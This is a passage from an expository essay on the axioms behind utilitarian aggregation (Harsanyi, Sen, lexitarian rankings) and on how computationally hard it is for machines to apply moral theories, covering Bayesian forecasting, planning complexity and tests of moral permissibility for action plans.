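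They also doubt that a planner should add up people's own utilities at all. In their example, three people get utilities of √*x*, *x* and *x*² from an amount *x* of some good. With 1 unit to share, the sum is greatest when the first person gets 0.25, the second 0.75 and the third nothing. With 1.2 units, it is greatest when the first person gets about 0.05 and the third about 1.15, so the second person loses their whole share even though there is more to go around.

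### Is it welfare that the theorem adds up?

The most discussed objection comes from Sen and John Weymark. Suppose that welfare has a scale of its own, and that Ana's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of their welfare. A guaranteed welfare of 25 is then as good for Ana as an even chance of 100 or 0, since √25 is 5 and half of √100 is also 5. Harsanyi's premises can all hold, but outcomes are then ranked by the sum of the square roots. The outcome (36, 36) scores 12 and (100, 0) scores 10, so the first is better. Under classical utilitarianism, where welfare itself is added up, the second is better, by 100 to 72.

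In this example, welfare and utility rank Ana's outcomes in the same order but differ in the size of the gaps between them. Unless something connects the two scales, the theorem is compatible with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Sen thought he could judge the size of welfare gaps by introspection. Harsanyi called it a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" to put one set of numbers into the social sum and call something else welfare.

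Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Before decision theory, she argues, words like "well-being" did not refer to one definite numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but the way they used these words did not settle what it meant for one improvement to be exactly twice as large as another. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore entitled to settle it by adopting the scale that comes from lotteries.

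Her defence is less help to a theory whose scale is already fixed, as Alexander's is. On his scale, an hour at a steady 0.5 is worth 1,800 happiness-seconds and half an hour is worth 900, whatever anyone thinks about risk. That leaves open whether a guaranteed half hour is exactly as good for Ana as an even chance of the hour or nothing. If the guaranteed half hour is better, as a cautious person would say, Harsanyi's premises do not support a sum of happiness-seconds.

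Hammond avoids the gap by defining a person's welfare as whatever function one ought to maximise, on average, in decisions that affect only that person. Welfare is zero at the level where it becomes right to bring someone into existence. Society may set this level well above a life barely worth living, and Hammond uses this to escape the Repugnant Conclusion. But the theory then yields no verdict until someone decides what is right for each person taken alone. He grants that it remains "an empty shell" without substantive ethical claims.

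### The axiom that excludes lexical priority

If suffering has lexical priority, continuity fails. Take lifetime totals of 50, 1 and −1. Continuity requires some mixture of 50 and −1 to be exactly as good as 1 for certain. As with plan T, a rule that first minimises expected suffering ranks any mixture with a chance of −1 below 1 for certain. If −1 has no chance, the person gets 50 for certain, which is better than 1, so no mixture is exactly as good.

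Hammond gives an example showing that the other axioms permit such a ranking. It orders lotteries over three consequences by the probability of the first, and breaks ties by the probability of the second. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence because mixing two lotteries with the same other lottery, in the same proportion, shrinks the differences between their probabilities but cannot reverse them. Yet no assignment of utilities reproduces it. If the first consequence has a utility of 1, the third 0 and the second some number *v* in between, then a lottery with a nonzero chance of the first consequence smaller than *v*, and otherwise the third, has a lower expected utility than a certainty of the second, but the ranking places it higher.

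Hammond describes continuity as "minor but necessary", though it decides disputes about lexical priority. He derives completeness, transitivity and independence from three conditions on decisions made in several stages, one of which is that the act recommended in advance must still be recommended when the time comes. He points out that any ranking with those properties meets the three conditions, whether or not it is continuous. So someone who ranks suffering first can plan consistently. The objection to the rule is its treatment of small risks.

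Harsanyi's argument can survive without continuity, though it then supports more than one rule. In 2020, David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas proved a version that requires none of the expected utility axioms. They start with a single ranking of the prospects an individual might face, which applies to everyone and therefore includes comparisons between people. It may leave some prospects unranked and treat some goods as infinitely better than others. They place three conditions on the social ranking:

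1. Only the prospect that each person faces matters, not how people's results correlate.
2. If everyone faces the same prospect and is sure to end up equally well off, the social ranking agrees with the individual one.
3. Exchanging people's places makes no difference, even if the exchange happens in only one branch of a lottery.

One social lottery is then at least as good as another exactly when it would be at least as good for someone with an equal chance of being each member of the population. Under road A from the first example, such a person has a one in three chance of each of the welfare levels 9, 8 and −5. If the individual ranking goes by expected welfare, which is 4, 1 and ⅓ for the three roads, road A ranks first. If it minimises expected suffering first, which is 1⅔, 1 and 1⅓, road B ranks first. If it puts avoiding the worst result above all else, road C ranks first. Classical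 utilitarianism, ordered negative utilitarianism and leximin all satisfy the three conditions, so the choice between them depends on how a single person should weigh risks.

This is awkward for Alexander, who allows trade-offs within a life but not between lives. Suppose a gamble gives everyone the same outcome, which is a total of 50 each, except for a one in ten million chance of −1 each. Most people would choose this gamble for themselves over a certain total of 1. By the second condition, it is then better for society too, but a filter that minimises expected suffering rejects it. Alexander would have to deny the condition or hold that the gamble is bad for each person who would choose it.

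### Profiles, positions and four axioms

Rusonik and colleagues keep the sum but relax the premise that all goods lie on one scale. Their basic theorem uses no lotteries. A position is a condition a person may be in, such as being well fed, and a profile lists how many people occupy each position. Profiles contain no names, so any ranking of them is impartial. A social planner, such as a legislature or a government agency, ranks all the profiles.

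Two positions are comparable if enough people in the first are at least as good as one person in the second, and enough people in the second are at least as good as one in the first. The ranking must satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak Order | The ranking is complete and transitive |
| Union | Adding the same people to two profiles never changes their order |
| Monotonicity | Every profile is at least as good as the empty one |
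| Restricted Archimedeanity | If profile K is better than L, and all the positions involved are comparable, then for any I and J there is a number *n* such that I plus *n* copies of K is better than J plus *n* copies of L |

The last axiom means that a small advantage, repeated often enough, outweighs any fixed disadvantage. If treating one patient is better than feeding one person, replacing enough meals with treatments can make up for a shortage of a thousand meals elsewhere.

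A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is lexitarian. The planner sorts the positions into classes of decreasing importance and gives each position a nonnegative number *u*. To compare two profiles, the planner adds up *u* in each profile over everyone in the highest class. A lower class counts only if the profiles tie in every higher class. The numbers within a class are fixed except for their unit, and the planner never compares numbers from different classes.

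In the paper's example, medicine for the sick can justify giving other people somewhat less food, but art lessons for some can't justify worse nutrition for others. Suppose feeding a person counts for 2, treating a patient for 5 and giving someone art lessons for 1, with art in the lower-priority class.

| Plan | People fed | Patients treated | Art places | Food and health | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
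| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 11 | 0 | 251 | 0 |
| 3 | 99 | 10 | 10,000 | 248 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 98 | 11 | 5 | 251 | 5 |

Plan 4 is best, followed by plans 2, 1 and 3. Plan 2 beats plan 1 because one more treatment outweighs two fewer people fed. Plan 3 comes last because its 10,000 art places cannot make up for one person going hungry.

The axioms show why. Suppose plan 3 were at least as good as plan 1. By Union, the planner can remove the 99 fed people and 10 patients that the plans share, so 10,000 art places would be at least as good as one fed person. Art and food would then be comparable and belong to the same class. Plan 2's lead over plan 1 is smaller, at 1 point, but the fourth axiom lets the planner copy both plans until the lead is worth more than one fed person. The same argument then applies.

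Strengthening the fourth axiom restores classical utilitarianism. The stronger version drops the condition about comparable positions and requires that enough copies of K and L outweigh any difference. Everything then falls into one class, and the planner maximises a single sum. This theorem needs only Weak Order, Union and the stronger axiom. Adding Monotonicity just ensures that *u* is never negative, so a classical utilitarian who thinks some lives are worse than nothing can leave it out.

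Neither theorem takes *u* as given. If the planner finds five fed people as good as two treated patients, then a treated patient must count 2.5 times as much as a fed person. The numbers therefore describe the planner's trade-offs, and neither theorem needs the claim Sen disputes, that they measure happiness. Rusonik and colleagues want the planner to base the numbers on needs instead of wants, because people can agree more easily about needs. Nobody knows what music people will enjoy in 200 years, but they will need food and shelter. To find which class education belongs to, one can ask whether enough children losing their schooling could ever be worse than one child going hungry.

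### What counts as a position

A sufficiency threshold is easy to express. In the highest class, each person who has enough counts as 1 and everyone else counts as 0, while lower classes cover whatever else matters. But this allows any number of people to fall from just below the threshold to starvation if that lifts one person over it.

Leximin gives every level of welfare its own class, starting with the lowest, and the planner counts how many people reach each level. All three residents reach −5 under every road. Only two reach −4 under road A, so the planner rejects it. All three reach −3 under roads B and C, but all three reach −2 only under C, so the planner chooses C. Rusonik and colleagues consider leximin too extreme. If the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, leximin forbids reducing this to 390, however much food millions of others would gain. A planner who keeps all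 food in one class can make that trade and still refuse to exchange food for space trips.

The space trips show that the result depends on what a position describes. Suppose it describes a whole person, and being fed ranks above starving. Within the higher class, a fed person counts as 10, or 11 with a space trip. Giving eleven fed people a trip adds 11 to the sum, while letting another fed person starve removes only 10. The rule therefore lets one person starve so that eleven others can have trips, the kind of trade it was supposed to prevent.

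The remedy is to describe each need by its own position, so that each person appears once under food and once under travel. Food then comes first, as intended. But ten hungry people and ten unfulfilled people now give the same profile whether they are twenty different people or ten who are both. Union also becomes harder to accept, because the planner must ignore who is hungry when deciding who should get the art classes.

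### Alexander's filters under the same axioms

The repaired filters minimise total suffering and then apply leximin. They can also rank profiles of lifetime totals, since Alexander enters a zero for anyone who does not exist. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies Union because extra people add the same suffering to both profiles and the same entries to both sorted lists. But it violates Monotonicity, since a single life at −1 ranks below an empty world.

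Rusonik and colleagues adopt Monotonicity because they do not want a planner to decide that some lives are not worth living. But Monotonicity and Union together imply that adding people never makes a profile worse, even if their lives contain nothing but agony. Anyone who thinks it wrong to create such a life will agree with Alexander here. The theorem can be adapted to do without Monotonicity, in which case *u* may be negative, but the definition of comparable positions must also change.

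The filters also violate the fourth axiom, even among happy lives. One life at 2 is better than one at 1. Two lives at 1 are better than one at 2, because more beings then have a positive total. The positions are therefore comparable, and the axiom requires that raising enough lives from 1 to 2 can compensate for having one fewer person at 1. Under the filters, no number of raised lives is enough. For example, a million people at 2 rank below a million and one at 1.

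This second failure comes from treating each lifetime total as one position. For a fixed list of beings with whole-number totals, the repaired filters are an ordered series of sums. The first sum is total suffering, counted as negative, and each later sum is the number of beings who reach a given level of welfare, starting with the lowest. If each life may occupy several positions and *u* may be negative, the filters have a lexitarian form. The theorem still would not determine which sum comes first, because the axioms allow the planner to put the classes in any order. It also could not include Selflessness, which depends on who is deciding, because profiles contain no names.

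### From a ranking to a decision

To include risk and time, Rusonik and colleagues redefine a position as a circumstance at a given date in a given possible state of the world. With further axioms, each person's circumstance counts for *u* × *p* × *δ*ᵗ, where *p* is the probability of that state, *t* is the number of periods until that date and *δ* is a discount factor. In the lexitarian version, the planner adds up these products separately for each class. One of the new axioms keeps a circumstance in the same class however improbable it is, so a one in ten million chance of one person going hungry outranks the certainty of art lessons for everybody. Small risks therefore cause the same problem here as they did for Alexander.

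As with Alexander's filters, exact ties will be rare. Rusonik and colleagues reply that people can measure needs only roughly, and that a government may fund an opera if the money would make no noticeable difference to more basic needs. But this can make the ranking circular, which breaks their first axiom. Suppose that differences in food and health are noticeable only if they are at least 2 points, and that three plans score 250, 249 and 248 on food and health and provide 0, 1 and 2 art places. The second plan beats the first on art, the third beats the second on art, and the first beats the third on food and health.

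Even a council that accepted every axiom would need someone to predict the profile that each option leads to. When the options are combinations, it would also need a way to find the best one. Hammond compares this to chess, where Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that each player has an optimal strategy, with a move for every possible position. Hammond considers it inconceivable that anyone could find such a strategy, because the game is so complicated.

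## Where the computational cost comes from

Alexander admits that his system needs a "vast amount of computation" even in the simplest situations, though he thinks it is arguably not much harder to use than other popular utilitarian theories. He does not say which part requires so much computation. Mia's decision involved three options and four beings, so the table had only twelve numbers, and a person could apply the axioms on paper in a few minutes. If her case needs vast computation, most of it must go into producing those numbers.

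An agent has to predict the outcome of each option, search through the options, and compare the outcomes. To separate the computation each task requires, Stenseke uses an oracle, a concept from complexity theory. The oracle is an imagined device that gives the outcome of any option in one step. An agent with an oracle still has to search and compare, while an agent with a complete table of outcomes only has to compare.

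### Comparing the outcomes

Suppose the table has *m* options and *n* beings, and each entry is already a single lifetime total. The repaired version of Alexander's procedure then involves this work:

1. Five adjusting axioms remain after Inconsequence, and each changes an entry at most once. This takes at most 5 × *m* × *n* steps.
2. Adding up the suffering under every option takes *m* × *n* steps.
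3. Sorting an outcome from worst to best takes about *n* × log₂ *n* steps. A computer can sort the numbers into pairs, merge the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Each round handles all *n* numbers, and log₂ *n* is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to *n*.
4. Leximin compares the best outcome so far with the next one, position by position, which takes at most *m* × *n* steps in all.

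The total is about *m* × *n* × (log₂ *n* + 7) steps. With 1,000 options and 8 billion people, the table has 8 trillion entries and log₂ *n* is about 33, so the procedure takes 8 trillion × 40, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴, steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would finish in under four days. A thousand such computers, each sorting a different option, could finish in about five minutes.

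Classical utilitarianism needs one addition per entry, which takes the same computer a little over two hours. Alexander's system therefore takes about 40 times as long on this menu, or less if only one option survives the filter against suffering, because the computer can then skip the sorting. For a fixed menu, his comparison with rival theories is fair.

His original five-step equality procedure is slower but also tractable. After the first round, if a round eliminates no option, there is nobody new to set aside and the procedure stalls. Each later round must therefore eliminate at least one option, so there are at most *m* rounds. Each round goes through the remaining table about three times to count the positive totals, find the lowest, and look for people whose total never varies. The total is at most 1.5 × *m*² × *n* steps, or about 140 days for the same table.

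Inconsequence can require more computation because it adds up whole lives. With one figure per year for 80 years, the table requires 640 trillion additions, which would take about a week. With one figure per second, the additions would take more than 600,000 years. The work grows only in proportion to the number of figures, and the axioms are not the bottleneck, since nobody could supply 2.5 billion forecasts for each life.

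### Searching for the best plan

If the agent can do only one of *n* acts, the search is easy. Stenseke gives a program that queries the oracle about each act and remembers the best so far, which takes 3 + 5*n* steps. It cannot skip an act, since that act might be the best. If the oracle returns several values for each act, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and the agent adds them up, the work is proportional to the number of acts times the number of values per act.

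The number of questions rises when the agent can combine acts. It rises further if their order matters, as when a town has to train nurses before it opens a hospital.

| What the agent may do | Plans for *n* acts | 4 acts | 10 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act | *n* | 4 | 10 |
| One or two acts, order irrelevant | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 10 | 55 |
| One or two acts, order matters | *n*² | 16 | 100 |
| Any number of acts, order irrelevant | 2ⁿ − 1 | 15 | 1,023 |
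| Any number of acts, order matters | about 2.718 × *n*! | 64 | 9,864,100 |

Here *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The values in the rows for one or two acts grow no faster than the square of *n*, so those problems are tractable. The values in the last two rows grow much faster, so those problems are intractable even though the oracle forecasts each plan in a single step.

Whether an agent has to ask about every plan depends on how the value of a plan relates to the values of its parts. Suppose a council has asked about 1,022 of the 1,023 combinations of ten projects, and the best so far is worth 50. If the value function is arbitrary, the last combination could be worth 51 or −51 whatever the other answers were, so the council has to ask about it to know which combination is best.

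If values are additive, the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its acts. The council then needs to evaluate each of the ten projects only once, and should carry out every project with a positive value. This method fails when projects interact. A clinic that nobody can reach and a bus route to an empty field may each be worth −1 alone, while the two together are worth 6. A council that judged them separately would reject both.

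In an intermediate case, only pairs of projects interact. For 30 projects, the oracle can reveal all the relevant figures in 465 answers, but finding the best combination can still be hard. Suppose each project is worth 1 by itself and each clashing pair loses 2. Dropping one project from a clashing pair always improves the plan, so the best plan is the largest set of projects without a clash. Finding this set for an arbitrary pattern of clashes is a standard NP-hard problem.

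The computation can be hard in two ways. When the value function is arbitrary and the agent can learn it only by querying the oracle, it needs 2ⁿ − 1 answers, whether or not P equals NP. When a short list of figures or a formula determines the value, a program can use that structure, and the only reason to think no fast method exists is the belief that P differs from NP. Stenseke presents the salad problem as an example of both, since he counts every combination and also calls the problem NP-hard.

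### How the first filter complicates the search

Additivity simplifies the computation more for classical utilitarianism than for Alexander's version. Suppose each reform raises or lowers each person's welfare by a fixed amount, regardless of which other reforms are adopted. A classical utilitarian can then add up each reform's effects on everybody and adopt the reforms with a positive sum. But total suffering is still not additive, because a gain in a person's welfare reduces suffering only until that welfare reaches zero.

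Suppose Ana will end at −9 and Ben at 9 if the council does nothing. The council can adopt any combination of four reforms, which would move 2, 3, 6 and 8 units of welfare from Ben to Ana. Total welfare is zero under every combination, so classical utilitarianism ranks them all equally. Alexander's first filter selects the combinations with the least suffering, and nobody suffers only if the reforms move exactly 9 units. The council must therefore adopt the reforms worth 3 and 6 and no others.

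With more reforms, this becomes the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. That problem is NP-complete, so finding the plan with the least suffering is NP-hard, even with two people and additive effects. Leximin has the same difficulty, since transferring any amount other than the target leaves one of the two people below zero. Alexander's system can therefore be much harder to apply than classical utilitarianism when acts can be combined.

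This example is easier when the numbers are small, because a computer can keep a list of the totals it has reached so far and update it for each reform. For 30 reforms that move at most 1,000 units altogether, this takes about 30,000 steps. But a larger population can make the problem hard again, even when every effect is a single unit. Suppose each neighbourhood has one resident at −1, who gains 1 from every project that serves the area, and one at 1, who loses 1 from each one. A plan without suffering has to serve each neighbourhood exactly once. Deciding whether such a plan exists is the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete.

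### Forecasting without an oracle

Real agents must work out the consequences of their acts from what they know about causes. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each uncertain event to the events that directly depend on it, together with the probabilities of each event. Stenseke illustrates these networks with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person.

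| Event | Directly depends on | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is a public holiday | nothing | 1 |
| It is raining | nothing | 1 |
| At least two operators are working | holiday | 2 |
| The operators are stressed | holiday, rain, operators working | 8 |
| A trolley runs away | operators working, stress | 4 |
| Someone pulls the lever | runaway trolley | 2 |
| The trolley is heading for five people | lever | 2 |
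| The trolley is heading for one person | lever | 2 |

An event that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of "yes" and "no" among those three. The network needs 22 altogether. Without its structure, specifying the probability of every combination of the eight events would take 255.

The saving depends on drawing the right arrows, and this network is missing two. If nobody pulls the lever, the five people are in danger when a trolley has run away and safe otherwise, so the danger cannot depend on the lever alone. Adding the missing arrows, from the runaway trolley to the last two events, would raise the number of probabilities to 26.

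A woman deciding whether to pull the lever has to remove the arrow that leads into it before she uses the network to forecast the effect of her act. People usually pull the lever because a trolley has run away, so seeing someone pull it is evidence of danger. But her pulling it does not make a runaway trolley more likely.

Once she has the probabilities, she can find the chance that the trolley is heading for the five by adding up the 128 combinations of the other seven events. With 50 events in the network, she would have to add up about 563 trillion combinations. Some networks allow a shortcut. If 50 events form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before, a program can calculate the probabilities one event at a time and discard the earlier ones. With yes-or-no events, this takes about 200 steps.

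### Why exact forecasts are NP-hard

No known method works quickly for every network. Stenseke cites Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference (calculating such probabilities exactly) is NP-hard. We can see why by turning a logical puzzle into a network.

Toss three fair coins, A, B and C, and suppose that an alarm sounds only if all of these conditions hold:

- A or B is heads.
- A is tails or C is heads.
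- B or C is tails.

Only two of the eight possible results, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-tails, satisfy all three conditions, so the chance of the alarm is 2/8, or 0.25. The coins, the conditions and the alarm can all be events in a Bayesian network, which stays small if it checks the conditions one after another.

With *n* coins and a longer list of conditions, the chance of the alarm is the number of results that satisfy every condition, divided by 2ⁿ. This chance is above zero exactly when at least one such result exists. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete. A fast method of exact inference would solve it and also count the satisfying results. Exact inference is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems associated with NP.

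This is especially troublesome for a rule that gives lexical priority to suffering, because even a tiny chance of suffering can determine which plan the rule selects. If one plan harms nobody and another ruins a life when the alarm sounds, applying a filter based on expected suffering requires determining whether the probability of the alarm is exactly zero.

Approximate inference is also NP-hard in general, but inference remains easy in networks that resemble chains or trees. Stenseke notes that the real causes may not form such a network. Someone who leaves out arrows to speed up the calculation may get an exact answer for a network that misrepresents those causes.

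Forecasting also takes work that a count of computational steps does not measure. Someone has to find out which events matter and estimate their probabilities, and a faster computer does not provide missing evidence about how often tired operators lose control of a trolley.

### When the situation keeps changing

Often an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. A Markov decision process describes this by listing the possible states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each move. The reward could be the change in total welfare. A policy specifies an action for every state.

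If the description of one of these problems lists every state, and the agent always knows which state it is in, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time. Stenseke's claim that the problems are generally intractable even when they are finite therefore needs qualifying. The difficulty returns when the description is compact. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, distinguish flat descriptions, which list the states, from propositional ones, which describe them by facts that are true or false. Thirty such facts can describe more than a billion states, so a method that examines every state takes time exponential in the number of facts.

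In *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) find that, for compactly described domains, many problems of testing or finding small plans are complete for classes from NP to PSPACE. One of these classes, PP, contains questions such as whether a given plan succeeds in more than half of the equally likely courses of events. Another, NP^PP, contains questions such as whether such a plan exists. The second question combines the difficulties of forecasting and search, because the agent has to find a good plan among many and each candidate is hard to evaluate.

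An agent may also be unable to see which state it is in. Suppose a nurse treats an infection for ten days. Each day she chooses one of three treatments, and afterwards a test, which is sometimes wrong, comes back positive or negative. Her plan must specify a treatment for each day and for every record of results she might have by then. There is one possible record on the first day, two on the second, four on the third and 512 on the tenth, making 1,023 over the ten days. The number of possible plans is 3¹⁰²³, which has 489 digits.

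Her problem is formally a partially observable Markov decision process. Stenseke reports that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the version with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. With no limit on the number of steps, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can return the right answer in every case. Undecidability matters little for Alexander's system if the list of beings is fixed, because their totals stop changing when they die. It could matter if the agent had to consider an endless series of generations.

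A decision can be hard to compute even without uncertainty. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and the children left alone keep getting into mischief. The manager has to decide which children should get attention at each moment. This is a restless bandit problem, and finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even if the manager can predict exactly how each child will behave with and without a babysitter. The choices interact because attention to one child now changes what the others will need later.

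Other people's expectations add further work. If Ana's choice depends on what she thinks Ben will do, and his on what he thinks she will do, a forecast has to model each person's beliefs about the other. One method uses several models of the other agent at each level of reasoning. With four models and four levels, it has to solve 256 partially observable problems. Experiments suggest that people reason to an average depth of about 1.5 levels.

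### Does following rules cost less?

Judging acts by rules, as deontology (an ethics of duties) does, may not avoid most of this computation. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, finds that consequentialism and deontology belong to equivalent complexity classes, while hedonism is easier to compute than both. For each theory, he defines a condition that an action must satisfy and analyses how long it takes to check.

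Stenseke finds that the computational cost of deontology depends on the version. In the simplest version, the agent looks up the right response to its situation in a table, which takes only one step. He also considers the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. An agent could apply it by checking each act against its own preferences or against those of everyone else. The table below also includes a utilitarian test, which sums how far each act satisfies everyone else's preferences.

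| Test | Steps | 10 acts, 5 preferences each, 1,000 other people |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the response | 1 | 1 |
| Golden rule, own preferences | acts × preferences | 50 |
| Golden rule, others' preferences | acts × preferences × people | 50,000 |
| Add up others' satisfied preferences | acts × preferences × people | 50,000 |

The golden rule requires as much computation as the utilitarian test once it takes everyone's preferences into account, which is one way to get the equality that Reynolds finds. If hedonism means that agents consider only their own pleasure, it leaves out the factor for other people, which would explain why it is easier to compute. Deontology requires less computation in a model where the rules are a ready-made list, or where the consequentialist has to choose among combinations of acts but the deontologist only has to check one act. Stenseke reports an analysis of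 this kind, in which utilitarian verdicts on plans are PSPACE-complete and some deontological ones take linear time.

Treating the list as ready-made also leaves out some of the work. If a situation consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, a complete table needs more than a billion entries, and someone has to determine the right response for each one. A shorter list can use general rules such as "do not harm others", but then the agent needs the Bayesian network again to predict which acts cause harm. Stenseke therefore rejects the general claim that deontology is computationally simpler. The comparison makes sense only when the rules are specified and both agents have the same information and choices.

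### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

After reviewing these and many other problems, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He means, roughly, machines that always find the exact solution their moral theory requires, and do so efficiently. He focuses on exact solutions because he interprets the theories as demanding the best option, and because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough.

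The conclusion assumes that P differs from NP and that no physical computer is more than polynomially faster than a standard one, which is the extended Church–Turing thesis. Stenseke writes that his conclusion holds if this thesis is false, but he must mean true, because if it were false, some new kind of machine might solve the hard problems quickly. He also states in a footnote that PSPACE-hard problems remain intractable even if P equals NP. This does not follow, because P could also equal PSPACE.

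Some of the results he collects support the word "impossible" better than others. Undecidability supports it because extra time cannot help, but his undecidable planning problem has an unlimited horizon. An exponential number of questions to the oracle is also certain to be needed, but only if the value function is arbitrary. NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness make it unlikely that any method is fast on every input, but a slow method can still give the perfect answer. With an oracle, a computer could check all 1,048,575 combinations of 20 projects in a fraction of a second, but the same method would take far too long for 100 projects.

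Stenseke's conclusion needs only a single family of hard cases, because a machine that fails in one case is not perfect. But by this standard no timetabling machine is perfect either, because timetabling is NP-hard, and schools still use computers to make timetables. His result rules out a guarantee for every possible input, but it does not show how often a machine would fail to find the best plan for a hospital's patients, or how much worse the machine's choice would be.

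Stenseke acknowledges that small inputs may cause no trouble, that many NP-hard problems are hard only in one part of the input, and that worst-case results alone cannot show whether a learning method will work in practice. For example, a program that learns by trial and error and starts with no knowledge may need exponentially many actions to reach its goal, but a simple change in its starting values or in how it represents the task can make the problem tractable.

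Simple models also don't show that moral problems are typically easy. The trolley network is small because its author chose eight events, and an additive value function is simple because it ignores interactions such as the one between the clinic and the bus route. Solving a simplified model can be quick and still lead to the wrong act. To find out how hard moral decisions usually are, researchers would need to measure how long exact methods take to solve a representative sample of real ones, described in enough detail to include the interactions that matter.

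## Programs that judge whole plans

Under some moral principles, a program can judge a finished plan by following it step by step and looking at where it leads, but under others, judging a single plan is as hard as planning itself. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel worked out how hard the judgment is under six principles. *Felix Lindner Publications* records a 2020 journal version, as well as an earlier system of Lindner's that ran on a robot called IMMANUEL, judged single acts and could explain its verdicts.

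### The trolley problem as a planning task

A planning task consists of variables that describe the situation, actions that change them, a starting state and a goal. An action can have a precondition, and its effects can depend on the state in which it happens. Some actions are the agent's own, and others are events that occur at fixed times whatever the agent does. Lindner and colleagues add a utility for every fact and for each of the agent's actions. Their trolley model has four variables:

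| Variable | Possible values | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Man on the left track | alive, dead | 1, −1 |
| Five people on the right track | alive, dead | 5, −5 |
| Trolley | at the start, on the left track, on the right track | 0 |
| Lever | left, right | 0 |

At the start everyone is alive and the lever points right. The agent can pull the lever, an action with a utility of 0, or do nothing. At time 1 the trolley moves onto the track that the lever points to, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The goal is for the five to be alive.

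The value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of all the facts in its final state. If the agent pulls the lever at time 0, the man dies and the five live, so the sum is 5 − 1 = 4. If the agent does nothing, the sum is 1 − 5 = −4. In a second model, the agent stands on a footbridge beside a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. The final sums are again 4 and −4. The act of pushing has its own utility of −1, but the sums exclude it because they cover only facts.

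A program could instead judge each action by the state it immediately produces, but it would reject any plan in which an early loss leads to a later gain. Suppose a village has running water, with a utility of 2, and a leaking water main, with a utility of −5. The sum is −3. Replacing the main requires shutting off the water, which changes the 2 to −2 and lowers the sum to −7. The new main changes the −5 to 5, and turning the water back on brings the sum to 7. A program that judged only the shut-off would compare −7 with −3 and forbid it, so the main could not be replaced.

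Because only the final state counts, this plan scores 7 whether the water is off for an hour or a month. The two cases would differ in Alexander's happiness-seconds. To capture this difference in a planning task, the modeller (whoever writes the task) has to add a fact such as "the village went without water for a month", which stays true once it becomes true, and give it a negative utility.

### Six tests

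Lindner and colleagues turn each principle into a test. They treat any fact with a negative utility as a harm.

| Test | A plan passes if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions has a negative utility | pass | fail | pass | linear time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable final state has a greater sum | pass | pass | fail | PSPACE-complete |
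| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any of the final harms | fail | fail | pass | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would have avoided any of the final harms | fail | fail | fail | PSPACE-complete |
| No instrumental harm | none of the final harms is a means to the goal | pass | fail | pass | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets five conditions | pass | fail | fail | co-NP-complete |

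Pulling the lever fails the do-no-harm test because the man would live if the agent didn't pull it. Doing nothing passes because it contains no action to leave out, so the test treats causing a death differently from allowing one. The Asimovian test removes that difference. It follows Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to cause harm or to allow it through inaction. Every plan in the trolley model fails this test, whether one person dies or five, because each plan leads to at least one death that another plan would avoid.

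To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes the harmful effect from the agent's actions and reruns the plan. If pushing the man did not leave him dead on the track, the trolley would kill the five, so his death is a means to saving them. When the agent pulls the lever, the five survive whether or not the man on the other track dies, so his death is a side effect.

A plan passes the double-effect test if it meets these conditions:

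1. It passes the deontological test.
2. The goal includes something good.
3. The goal includes nothing bad.
4. It passes the test of no instrumental harm.
5. The final sum is above zero.

Pushing the man fails on conditions 1 and 4. Doing nothing fails on condition 5, since its sum is −4.

### Why a one-step plan can be hard to judge

The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete because it depends on whether the agent could have reached a better outcome. The proof starts from the fact that deciding whether a planning task has any solution is PSPACE-complete.

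Any such task, for example a sliding-tile puzzle, can be extended with two lamps. The agent can light the green lamp at any time but the red one only when the puzzle is solved. Each lit lamp has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0. The plan of lighting the green lamp and stopping ends with a sum of 1. If the puzzle has a solution, this plan fails, because the agent could have lit both lamps for a sum of 2. Otherwise no plan can have a sum above 1, so this one passes. A fast way to judge this one-step plan would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether a given planning task has a solution.

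The proof also has to show that a moderate amount of memory is enough. To reject a plan, a program must find a better state and a route to it, and with 30 yes-or-no variables the route may take more than a billion steps. But the program doesn't have to store the whole route. To check whether it can get from one state to another in eight steps, it tries each possible halfway state and checks whether each half can be done in four. It checks each half the same way, by halving again. The search may take far too long, but at any time the program stores only one halfway state for each level of halving, or about 30 for a route of a billion steps.

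The same reasoning applies to the Asimovian test. If the unsolved puzzle is itself the harm, doing nothing passes the test exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

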